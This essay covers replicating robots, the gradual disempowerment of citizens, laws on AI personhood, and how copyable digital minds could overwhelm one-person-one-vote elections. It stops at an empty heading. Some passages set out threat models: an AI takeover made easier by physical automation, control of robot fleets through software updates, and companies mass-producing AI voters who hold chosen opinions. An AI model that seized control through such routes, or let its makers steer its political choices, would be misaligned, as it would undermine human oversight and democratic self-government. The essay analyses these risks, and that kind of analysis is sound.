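Hanson's conclusion about wages holds whether or not robots are property. He also considers free machines that have to pay off debts, which would compete for jobs just as hard. Ownership determines who receives the income. In IEEE Spectrum, he expects people who own land, or businesses that build, maintain or supply machines, to get richer about as fast as the economy grows.

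The owner of the first replicating factories would have a head start whose value depends on the doubling time. Suppose two companies start with the same number of robots and reinvest everything, but one starts two years earlier.

| Doubling time of the stock | First company's robots for each robot of the second |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 |
| 6 months | 16 |
| 3 months | 256 |

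If both continue to double at the same pace, this ratio stays the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth accelerates as an economy gets larger:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and k sets how fast its growth accelerates. If one economy starts twice as large as another, and k is set so that the larger one would become infinite after ten years, the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times its size after nine. The formula must fail before the tenth year, but a lead could become very large before then. Coefficient Giving compares the growing lead to two cyclists thirty seconds apart. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows even though the gap in time stays the same.

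Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined effort to keep its technology to itself. The country or its trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the remaining countries could trade with one another and grow faster as the larger economy. The United States, the largest economy, produces about a quarter. The leader would also have to stop others copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. American AI companies, for instance, would want to sell their services to German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the piece thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems had replaced the people who might leak them, so even a small country could outgrow the world with a long enough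 head start.

A company's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. If the company sells its robots, its customers own the growing stock. If several companies have replicating factories, competition pushes the price of robots down towards the cost of making them, and more of the income goes to whoever owns what robots can't copy, such as land and mineral deposits.

### Why governments might stop listening

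Governments depend on people for more than votes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A state has a reason to pay for schools if it needs skilled workers, and to grant political rights if it needs willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order to shoot.

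Robots could remove these reasons one at a time. If machines did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from their owners. If machines also did the policing and fighting, a government would have less to fear from strikes, protests or mutinies. Elections might continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without a plot by machines or anyone else, because companies and states would automate to keep up with their rivals.

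"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes a relative loss of human power from an absolute one. In the relative case, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what the state does. In the absolute case, they can't meet their basic needs because machines and the businesses that run them outbid people for land and energy.

Much of the evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, falsely claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) used Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates as examples of how pleasant life without necessary work could be, with free health care, undemanding government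 jobs and high life expectancy. Citizens of the Gulf states do live comfortably but lack political power, so these states fit relative disempowerment better than absolute. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that a state whose institutions are already strong can stay accountable to its citizens after it stops needing their taxes.

Paying everyone an income from taxes on robots would replace lost wages, but it could make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. *Position* therefore recommends passing such taxes early, while governments still need their citizens' support, but a later government could still repeal them.

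### Robots as an army

Forethought warns that if robots multiplied quickly, the country that led in AI and robotics could soon have a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world. A factory network that can double its output within a year can also double its weapons production, and the weapons wouldn't need soldiers. A small group that controlled such forces could seize power at home with much less help than a coup needs today.

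Forethought also warns that a faster industrial explosion would make an AI takeover possible sooner, because many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity require it to control machines in the physical world. Legal ownership would be little protection. If a million households each own a robot, but all the robots get software updates from one manufacturer, whoever controls the updates controls all the robots, whether that is the manufacturer, a hostile government or an AI system.

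Hanson thinks a war between robots and people is possible but unlikely. He argues that wars usually break out between separate nations or ethnic groups, not between groups like tall and short people, who live together, trade and marry. Robots in the same economy as people would have similar reasons to keep the peace. But the comparison leaves out that people would own the robots, and the argument doesn't cover robots whose owners order them to attack.

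### A long retirement

In the optimistic view, people would own the robots, tax them and live well, because even a small share of a fast-growing economy would be enough. In Hanson's basic example, output doubles every 18 months once machines can replace people. After ten years at that rate, 1% of output would equal everything the world produces today.

Moravec described how people might get their share. He saw that an economy could break down if robots made the goods and people sold each other services. Robots don't buy those services, so money would flow to the robot industries and not come back, until warehouses were full of goods that nobody could afford. The owners of the industries would still have money to spend, but he expected the majority to vote against living at their mercy. One remedy, which he credited to the engineer James Albus, was to give every citizen shares in trusts that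 owned the automated industries. Another was to tax robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth".

By about 2050, he thought, companies would run without any people, and human voters would control them through taxes and through laws built into their software. These laws would require companies to act together against any company that broke them. Large companies would have to split up so that none became too powerful. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), a shorter version of the essay, he called the result "paradise with plumbing". He thought it would have limits, since a community that taxed too heavily would drive its robot companies away.

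Moravec's plan relies on voters staying in charge, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. Moravec expected the companies to understand human psychology so well that they would steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". He was thinking of sales, but such companies could also steer how people voted on company taxes. Shares owned by citizens would be somewhat safer than pensions, because a government would have to confiscate property to take them away, but a government with a robot army could do that.

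Slow adoption would give people more time to settle these questions. Moravec expected adaptable general-purpose robots to find work everywhere between 2010 and 2020, but in August 2026 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk* still described humanoids as nowhere near ready for real-world deployment. Robot makers also still need human workers. Two days after his G20 forecast, Musk predicted that Tesla would probably have over 30,000 people working in Austin by 2028, up from about 16,500. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*, expects many of these jobs to last only while the company builds and starts up its production lines.

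## Whether a machine could become a citizen with a vote

While robots are property, they can affect elections only through the people who own or control them. A machine that voted for itself would need a different place in the law. People often run together four statuses that bear on this:

- moral status: its interests count for their own sake, so it is possible to wrong it;
- legal personhood: it can hold legal rights and duties, as a company can;
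- citizenship: it is a member of a particular state;
- the franchise: it may vote in that state's elections.

Having one of these doesn't automatically bring the next.

| | Moral status | Legal personhood | Citizenship where they live | Vote in national elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes | no | no | no |
| Company | no | yes | no | no |
| Resident foreigner | yes | yes | no | rarely |
| Child born to citizens | yes | yes | yes | no |
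| Adult citizen | yes | yes | yes | yes, with few exceptions |

Legal personhood, moral status, citizenship and the vote don't have to come in a fixed order. A company has legal personhood without moral status, and New Zealand lets permanent residents who aren't citizens vote in national elections. A parliament could therefore let machines vote without making them citizens, or make them citizens who can't vote.

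### Sophia and the "electronic person"

In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot made by a Hong Kong company. Journalists remarked that the robot seemed to have more rights than Saudi women. In *Robotic personhood and its potential impact to democracy*, the Hungarian constitutional lawyer Boldizsár Szentgáli-Tóth treats the grant of citizenship as marketing by a country that wanted to attract technology companies before its oil income declined.

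Szentgáli-Tóth also writes that the grant gave Sophia the right to vote, but he cites no law or electoral register. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy without national elections, so even human citizens have very little to vote on. The announcement shows that a government can call a machine a citizen, but not that a machine has ever had a political right it could use.

A state that seriously intended to make a robot a citizen would have to rewrite much of its citizenship law. People usually become citizens because of where they were born, who their parents are, or how long they have lived in a country. Szentgáli-Tóth asks whether a robot is born when it is built or when it is first switched on, and whether its parents are the researchers, the programmers or the person who activated it. He also asks whether it would come of age 18 years after activation. If so, a robot with a working life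 of ten years would never be old enough to vote.

In January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee voted 17 to 2 to begin drafting rules for robots, including a status more modest than citizenship, "electronic personhood", for the most sophisticated ones. Christopher Markou, then a doctoral student in law at Cambridge, compared this to the personhood of companies, which can sue and be sued. The draft also proposed a register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance for the damage they cause. These proposals address who pays after an accident, and they don't require giving robots citizenship or a vote. That February the full Parliament asked the European Commission to consider electronic personhood for the long term, but the European Union has not created the status.

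### American laws against AI personhood

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counted 12 US states where legislators had introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious, or both. Four of these states have passed laws, and the article reports that all four ban AI personhood.

Idaho was the first state to deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, in July 2022. Its law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", while companies and towns keep theirs. North Dakota followed in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah's 2024 law adds land, weather and plants to the list, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People* in the California Law Review. Tennessee's bill passed the two chambers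 by 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 and became law on 28 April 2026. It excludes software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the legal meaning of "person" (bill record on FastDemocracy).

The bills have done less well elsewhere. Oklahoma's passed the House by 94 to 2 but stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Ohio's was still pending in June. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, it would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts, running companies or marrying. It would also declare them "nonsentient entities", which would tell courts how to treat them but wouldn't determine whether they feel anything.

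The sponsors of these bills were mainly concerned with issues other than votes for machines. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's, told Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for events such as a self-driving car crash. A city's decision to give a river legal rights prompted Washington state's bill, which included AI in a long list. The Tennessee sponsors came closest to discussing elections. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems as candidates for public office.

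The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma's measure could have been written to lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. The laws are less permanent than this suggests, because a later legislature can repeal them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has also challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

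Some scholars think that giving autonomous AI systems a limited legal personhood, like a company's, could encourage them to behave safely and productively, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post also gives the counterargument that such systems could then legally accumulate resources and power. That would matter for elections even if machines never voted. American companies can spend money on campaign messages, for example, and a machine that owned property might do the same.

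### What a machine would need before it could vote

Szentgáli-Tóth opposes votes for today's robots and knew of no electoral system that was ready for them. For the future, he proposes sorting AI systems into five levels, similar to those used for self-driving cars, according to their autonomy, consciousness, memory and other humanlike abilities. Only systems in the top one or two levels would get a vote. He leaves the criteria for each level to later work, so we can't yet use the scale to determine whether a particular machine qualifies.

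His four requirements for a voter are a little more specific:

- autonomous thinking;
- the ability to remember;
- physical integrity, which seems to mean having a distinct body;
- an "accountable life span", because a machine that other people can switch on and off may be inactive for long periods.

He would relax the third if voting were electronic, since some AI systems have no body. But electronic voting would be difficult for robots because many security systems are designed to keep them out. A robot would also need a registered residence wherever elections are organised by district.

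The American law professor R. George Wright argues in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)* that even a conscious, self-aware machine wouldn't deserve constitutional rights unless it had two kinds of interests. It would need objective interests, meaning that things could go well or badly for it, and it would need to care about some of them. A forest arguably has an objective interest in not burning down, but it doesn't care. Similarly, a robot with no plans or fears might know that its owner was about to shut it down for good and not care.

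This is a better test than the four requirements because it explains what a machine would lose by not voting. A robot could think for itself, remember everything, have its own body and run for a century without caring who won an election. The test is also much harder to apply. Wright imagines a robot that raises an umbrella so that it won't rust. An observer would see the same behavior whether the robot was worried about rust or simply had a program for rainy days.

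### The case for letting machines vote

If a machine cared what happened to it, a law that let its owner erase it at any time would affect it as deeply as any law affects a person. Wright cites the US Supreme Court's view that voting protects people's other rights, and thinks such a machine would probably have an interest in voting for the same reason.

Children and resident foreigners also live under laws they can't vote on, but children grow up, and many foreigners can apply for citizenship or go home. A permanent ban would leave machines with no way to gain a say. Wright compares the idea that owners and users could consider the machines' interests when they vote to a similar argument once made against votes for women. The argument is weaker still for robots, because their owners would profit from their unpaid work. Laws against cruelty could protect machines without giving them a vote,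 as they protect animals, but those laws would last only as long as human voters wanted them.

The argument from competence is less convincing. A machine could read every party's programme and check the sums, and Szentgáli-Tóth thinks that campaigns might have to rely more on arguments and less on sentiment to win its vote. However, democracies don't make adults pass a test of political knowledge or give economists extra votes. Elections also settle what people want, which knowledge can't determine. A well-informed machine with no interests of its own could advise voters instead, but Wright worries that they would defer to it too readily. He cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the average expert did little better than guessing on many political and economic questions.

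A third argument is that equal minds deserve equal treatment. Markou imagines a robot that carries a perfect digital copy of somebody's brain, with the same memories, hopes and fears. If the original may vote, it is hard to explain why the robot may not, unless being made of flesh matters in itself. A machine and a person needn't be equally clever to count as equals. Wright describes an idea from political philosophy called a range property. Being inside a circle is one example, since a point near the edge is just as much inside as one at the centre. On this view, everyone above some threshold of mental ability counts as an equal, so a machine above it would qualify, and a superhuman one would get nothing extra.

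Szentgáli-Tóth replies that robots' bodies, needs and priorities are too different from ours for the comparison to hold. This answer is fair for today's robots but weak for a copied brain, which nobody has yet made. Wright worries about setting the threshold for constitutional rights too low. Engineers call a car autonomous if it brakes for a deer by itself. If that sort of autonomy were enough for constitutional rights, he thinks people might come to see such rights as arbitrary and stop making sacrifices for them, even when the rights belonged to humans. This is a reason to set the threshold high rather than to exclude every possible machine. Even a high threshold leaves open how many votes a mind should have once it can be copied.

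### The case against

The most immediate obstacle is the lack of an agreed test for sentience. Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine thinks by questioning it from behind a screen, but Wright notes the criticism that a machine can pass by joking, evading questions and changing the subject. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers who gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. In Wright's view, experience alone wouldn't be enough for a vote.

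In a survey by the marketing firm Fractl, reported by Fox News, 16% of users said they had wondered whether the AI they were talking to was sentient, and 22% said they had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot. Neither answer shows that users would support letting a chatbot vote.

The best reply is that people don't have to prove they are sentient before they vote, even though we can't observe one another's minds directly. But we have good reason to think other people's minds resemble our own, since they have similar brains and nobody designed them to pass our tests. How much harm a mistake does also depends on the right. A state loses little by wrongly protecting an unfeeling machine from cruelty, but wrongly giving millions of such machines the vote gives their makers control over part of the election.

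Even if the machines have minds, their makers could have too much influence over how they vote. Szentgáli-Tóth fears that interest groups would build robots to support them at the polls, and that parties would compete to produce more. Parents, schools and newspapers also shape human voters, but less reliably than a maker who could change the politics of a million robots with a software update the night before an election. Szentgáli-Tóth would require voting robots to be independent of human intervention. That would rule out remote updates, but the maker would still have chosen the robot's original preferences, and an inspector might be unable to tell those from opinions the robot had formed itself.

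Markou also asks what democratic interests voters would have if they didn't age, fall ill or die. A voter who can't be hurt by a war or a bad health service might choose carelessly. Human electorates change partly because old voters die and young ones replace them, while machines might keep the same opinions for centuries. But democracies let 95-year-olds vote on pensions and climate policy, though they may never see the results, and a machine that expected to last for centuries might take the distant future more seriously than people do. Voters also don't have to be punishable, since they face no penalty for choosing badly. If a machine committed electoral fraud, a court could take away its vote or any property it owned.

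In practice, an owner could probably control a robot's vote by threatening to switch it off, wipe its memory or sell it. A secret ballot protects human employees from this pressure because an employer can't read their memories, but a robot's owner might be able to find its vote in its memory. Machines could vote freely only if nobody else had such access and control, so a state that wanted independent machine voters would first have to stop people from owning them.

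## One person, one vote when a voter can be copied

Democracies let people have as many children as they like and give every adult citizen one vote. These rules are compatible because people multiply slowly. If every couple in a religious community had ten children and all of them stayed in the faith, the community would grow fivefold each generation. Starting from 1% of a country's voters, it would still take about 75 years to outnumber the rest, and many of the children would probably leave or vote against their parents. A digital mind with enough computers might make a million copies of itself in an afternoon, all starting with its opinions.

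The law professor Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, calls the problem of voters who can copy themselves the "Copy or Vote Paradox". Suppose an AI announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can prove it wrong. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders and described procreation as a basic civil right. Copying is the only way the AI knows to reproduce, so it claims a right to copy itself. The copies want to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually they want to vote. Because their number has no limit, they would overwhelm the system of government. Calo asks whether we would take away the right to copy or the right to take part.

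Counting copies as residents could change how many seats a state has in the House of Representatives, even if no copy voted. States get House seats in proportion to their number of residents, including children and noncitizens. The United States has about 340 million people and 435 House seats. If 34 million copies counted as residents of one state, it would gain about 40 seats, and its human voters would choose who filled them. Slave states once gained seats in a similar way, because three-fifths of the people they enslaved counted towards their population.

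In 2015, Calo saw little reason to expect human-level AI in the foreseeable future. He raised the paradox to show that scholars who study one narrow question at a time underestimate the problems conscious machines would cause. In The Boston Globe's *Robots Need Civil Rights Too* (2017), he asked what would happen if an AI could make 10 million versions of itself every second, and whether a robot would have to wait 35 years to run for president.

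In *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, the science fiction writer Eric James Stone imagines a 17-year-old AI with all the rights of an American citizen. It wants to be president, so it makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, it is 35 and old enough to run, and the copies are 18 and old enough to vote. Their personalities have diverged a little but are still similar, so the AI wins even if every human votes against it. Stone admits that this is an extreme case and that other AIs might copy themselves to vote against it.

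The AI would need far fewer than 250 million copies if human voters were closely divided, but the copies would have to live in the right states, because Americans choose their president state by state. In 2020, about 43,000 more votes for Donald Trump, spread correctly across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, would have tied the Electoral College.

### How few machine votes could change a result

Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and one million machine voters, and the machines double every year. After t years the machine share of the electorate is:

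2ᵗ / (100 + 2ᵗ)

The last column of the table shows how closely people would have to be divided for the machines to force a tie by all voting for the losing side.

| Year | Machine voters (millions) | Machine share | Human result that machines could turn into a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50.5 to 49.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 51 to 49 |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 52 to 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 7% | 54 to 46 |
| 4 | 16 | 14% | 58 to 42 |
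| 5 | 32 | 24% | 66 to 34 |
| 6 | 64 | 39% | 82 to 18 |
| 7 | 128 | 56% | machines outvote everyone |

If people split 52 to 48, a united machine bloc can tie the result in year 2 and reverse it in year 3, when machines are 7% of the electorate. Machines don't have a majority until year 7. Political parties would probably start competing for the bloc's support well before that.

Machine voters threaten elections much less if they disagree, so how similarly they vote matters as much as how many there are. If 60% of them back the losing side and 40% the winning side, every 100 machines narrow the gap by only 20 votes. Erasing a lead of 4 million then takes 20 million machines, a number reached between years 4 and 5. If each machine voted by coin toss, even 128 million of them would typically give one side a lead of only about 11,000 votes (the square root of 128 million).

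A voting age of 18 would delay every date in the table by 18 years without slowing the growth. The first million machines would vote in year 18, and machines would have a majority in year 25. The 128 million machines needed for that majority would already exist in year 7.

### Why copies might vote alike

An exact copy begins with the same memories, values and habits of reasoning as the original. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* warns that an AI system could multiply overnight into thousands or millions of near-identical versions with essentially the same interests. Even minds that aren't copies might vote alike. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that digital minds may behave very similarly because they share training data, designs or constraints.

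How long copies stay united depends partly on what they want. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman distinguish goals that refer to oneself from goals that don't. If a mind wants the country to have more forests, all its copies want that too. But if it wants to be rich, each copy wants the money for itself, and the copies may quarrel over it. They could still agree on policies that help all of them, such as cheap electricity for computers. Copies that led different lives for years would probably disagree more.

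A company could control the votes of the minds it makes without reprogramming or threatening them. It could create a thousand different minds, ask each about politics, and make a million copies of the one that agreed with the company most. The copies could vote freely by secret ballot and still give the company a million votes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives a similar reason for not letting companies vote: the people in charge of them would each gain several votes.

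Copying could also make campaigns unusually effective. Bostrom and Shulman point out that somebody with one copy of a mind could experiment on it to find its psychological weaknesses, then use what worked on all the other copies. A campaign might try ten thousand speeches on a private copy, resetting its memory after each one, and broadcast the most persuasive. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once minds that reliably support any cause can be mass-produced, a democracy must either change one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

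### Voters without bodies

Limits on robot manufacturing wouldn't protect elections from software voters. The supply of reducers currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, and at that rate, building 100 million robot voters would take 200 years. But *Digital Minds*, an article on research priorities, says the number of digital minds could explode if companies had a reason to make them.

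One computer could also serve many voters in turn. If a mind needed one minute to vote and the polls were open for 12 hours, a computer running one mind at a time could serve 720 voters. About 139,000 such computers could serve 100 million. Each mind would be a stored file for the rest of the year, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a mind that runs for one minute a year counts as a resident or a voter.

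A law that gave machines the vote would have to specify how to count minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that artificial persons might be able to split into any number of duplicates and merge again. An AI could split into a million voters on the morning of an election and merge by evening, perhaps remembering all million votes.

### Sharing the world with digital minds

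*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the most detailed argument about living with such a population. It begins with welfare rather than elections. A digital mind might be what the paper calls a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being than a person from the same resources. It might need very few resources to live, think thousands of times faster than we do, feel more intense or lasting pleasure, or have desires that are very easy to satisfy. If the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

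On a simple utilitarian view, people should then hand over everything and, if they were no longer useful, let humanity die out. Most people reject that view, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that much more ordinary principles, such as equal welfare payments, would also cause problems for people. Suppose the 100 million people in the electorate model each get a basic income of $10,000 from a fixed budget, and digital minds have an equal claim to it. By year 7 everyone gets about $4,400, and by year 10 about $890, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not a person. Political equality would be no easier to keep, because it would entitle an enormous machine majority to control both the payments and the system of property rights.

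Shulman and Bostrom think both sides could do very well out of a compromise. They compare three ways to divide the world's resources:

- people get everything;
- super-beneficiaries get everything;
- super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and people get 0.01%.

A utilitarian would consider the third option almost as good as the second. Most people might also find it nearly as good as the first, because digital minds could make the economy much larger. If it grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times what the world produces today.

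The harder problem is making the bargain last once people are a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They also suggest judging whether a rule for machines is fair by asking whether we would accept it for people in the same situation. This test rests on two principles. If two beings work in the same way and have the same conscious experience, a difference in what they are made of does not change their moral status, and neither does a difference in how they came into existence.

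Suppose people could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely limit births, perhaps by issuing permits or by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If people could make adult duplicates of themselves, countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most clones. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be fair for people, similar ones may be fair for digital minds.

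### Limits on copying

A permit system addresses the problem by limiting copying itself. If permits let the machine population grow by 10% a year, one million machine voters would take 48 years to reach 100 million. At 1% a year, they would take more than 460 years.

Deposits are a weaker limit, because the rich can pay them. At $1,000 per mind, adding the 4 million votes needed to tie a 52 to 48 election with 100 million voters would require $4 billion, which hundreds of billionaires could afford. Unlike money spent on advertising, the deposits would go towards supporting the new voters, who could help win the next election too.

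Anyone with a hidden computer could evade either system. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society must be able to monitor what happens inside any privately owned computer powerful enough to house minds. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report whether it had found a crime and then erase its memory of everything else. This might protect privacy, but governments would need such inspectors in every country, since copies made abroad could apply to immigrate.

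An illegal copy that has already been made is harder to deal with. If the state gives it a vote, its maker's crime has succeeded. If the copy is a person and the state deletes it, the state has killed somebody for an offence that its maker committed. Bostrom and Shulman would consider letting it live with less political power than similar minds.

Another idea is to punish illegal copying by transferring the maker's property, vote and other rights to the copy. A human maker would have a lot to lose, but a digital mind might not care which of two identical minds had its rights, as long as one of them did. But if it made 100 copies, each would get a hundredth of its property, perhaps too little to live on.

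### One vote divided among copies

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that someone who makes duplicates of themselves might have to share their voting power with them. A voter and their first copy would each have half a vote, and if both then copied themselves, each of the four would have a quarter. Copying would therefore never increase their total number of votes. Under this rule, the 128 million machines in year 7 of the electorate model would still have only one million votes between them.

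A rule against extra votes for copies works only if officials can tell a copy from a new mind. A maker could change a copy's name, memories and tastes, keep its political opinions, and register it as a new voter. Or it could train a million separate minds to hold the same political opinions without copying any of them. A limit on how similar two voters may be would catch some of these cases, but makers would adjust the machines' minds to differ just enough to pass.

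Making copies share one vote could also be unfair to the original. If a thief stole a mind's file and ran 99 copies, the victim would have a hundredth of a vote. The copies might be innocent too, and after 30 years of separate lives they could have little in common. Identical twins each get a full vote, but parents can't produce them in large numbers just before an election.

A simpler version gives the vote to the original alone, or lets the original and its copies decide together how to cast it. This is fairly easy for people, because citizenship usually begins at birth. If someone made a digital copy of their brain, the person and the copy would still have one vote between them. But a mind that began as software may have no meaningful original, because every copy of the file is identical. The state would have to attach the vote to something else, such as a secret digital key. Anyone who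 obtained the key could cast the vote, and the owner of the computer running the software would be in a good position to steal the key.

Votes tied to originals would also need to expire. Suppose 1.25 million of the 100 million human voters die each year, young people replace them, and everyone who dies leaves a digital copy that inherits their vote. After 80 years, copies of the dead would have as many votes as the living, even though nobody had made more than one copy.

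### What the vote is supposed to measure

In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez asks the philosopher Jeff Sebo whether copies of a mind are one person or several, whether the original owns them, and whether they may vote. Sebo, who directs a programme on minds and ethics at New York University, answers that whether they may vote depends on what voting is for. It might be a way to find the truth by combining many points of view, or simply a way to count what people want.

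If elections are meant to find the truth, a million identical voters should have roughly the influence of one, because the extra copies add very little. Suppose 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right about a factual question. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are copies that reason identically from the same evidence, they are either all correct or all wrong, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

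If elections count what people want, every copy with wants of its own has a claim to a vote. A million copies threatened with deletion would be a million individuals with something to lose, even if they all had the same opinions. Sebo recognises the danger that such a majority would tyrannise everyone else, but thinks that, on our current understanding of democracy, it should perhaps still decide the outcome. This view seems right for copies that live separate lives, but is much less convincing for copies that run for a minute to vote and then merge.

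Sebo also asks whether some votes should count for more than others, for example because some voters are less likely to have morally important interests. He worries that people would then rate people above machines, while machines did the opposite. A fixed weight also wouldn't delay a machine majority for long. If each machine's vote counted for a tenth of a person's, machines that doubled every year would gain a majority of the votes 3.3 years later than with full votes.

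Weighting votes by thinking speed would cause another problem. Faster minds need more computing power, so the rich could buy extra votes by running their minds faster. The argument for weighting is that a four-year government lasts the equivalent of 40 years for a mind that thinks ten times as fast as a person, which might seem to justify giving that mind more say over who governs.

A stranger proposal would replace voting with a shared representative, a new digital mind to which each citizen would contribute some memories. When it governed, it would know what it was like to lose a child or live in poverty. It would merge duplicate memories, so copying oneself would bring no extra influence. But whoever decided which memories were duplicates, and how to combine the rest, could largely decide what the mind believed.

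### Waiting periods

A delay between a mind's creation and its first vote would stop anyone from making a million voters the day before an election and merging them afterwards. It would also give copies time to develop different opinions. But Stone's AI gets around an 18-year wait by planning ahead, and minds could deliberately keep their opinions unchanged.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a voting age of 18 means calendar years or years the voter has experienced. According to Shulman and Bostrom, digital minds with enough hardware could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience 18 years in less than a week. If only calendar years counted, it would experience 18,000 years before it could vote.

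A digital mind, like a robot that wears out after ten years, might never reach voting age. Shulman and Bostrom think companies might frequently delete old minds and run newer, more productive ones on the same computers. An owner who disliked a mind's politics could also replace it before its first election.

Instead of a fixed wait, a state could require proof that a copy had changed. A general test of difference would be easy to cheat, because a copy could change thousands of trivial preferences and keep its political ones. A test of political difference would be worse, because officials who decided how a copy's opinions must differ from the original's before it may vote would be choosing part of the election result.

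### Separate chambers and guarantees for people

A parliament could have one chamber elected by people and another by machines, with every law needing the approval of both. Then neither group could outvote the other, however many copies existed. But the two chambers could block each other indefinitely, which would favour whoever preferred the existing laws. In the machine chamber, the mind that copied itself most would still win. And if digital copies of dead citizens could vote in the human chamber, it would have the same problem.

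Fixed shares in a single chamber have a similar weakness. Lebanon divides its parliament equally between Christians and Muslims, whatever their numbers. It has not held an official census since 1932, partly because a new count would reopen the argument over the shares. A fixed share for machines would stop their influence from growing, but even a small one could be decisive. If machines held four of 100 seats and the human parties won 50 and 46, the machines could tie any vote by siding with the smaller party.

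A constitution could instead protect things such as people's property, basic income and right to vote in clauses that are hard to change. In the electorate model, requiring two-thirds of voters to approve any change would protect people for only one year longer than requiring a simple majority, and requiring three-quarters would protect them for about a year and a half longer. A clause that nobody could legally change would last longer, but only if judges, police and soldiers kept obeying it.

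Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems could enforce such guarantees. Exact copying causes the problem, but it would help here because every new enforcer could have the same commitment to minority rights as the first. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the same method could preserve a tyranny just as reliably.

Makers could also design machine voters to want the guarantees. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the objection that this resembles genetically engineering children to obey their parents. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. A well-designed mind might also respect people's interests without inner conflict. But elsewhere Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent is poor protection. Programmers who can make a hundred million voters protect human property can also make them support a particular party.

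### No vote for machines

The simplest rule is to give machines other rights but not the vote. *Personhood for Digital Minds Is Good* makes a case for letting digital minds take part in markets as companies do. It leaves out voting because we have no good defence against sybil attacks, in which one participant pretends to be many. Digital minds could still lobby officials, though this might help them win favours at everyone else's expense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is also a case for rights to own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier.

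Machines without votes could still pay for campaigns, persuade voters, or threaten to move their businesses abroad. A rule denying machines the vote would also need to cover digital copies of human citizens, who would object strongly to losing a vote they had used all their lives.

### Would machines be a disenfranchised majority?

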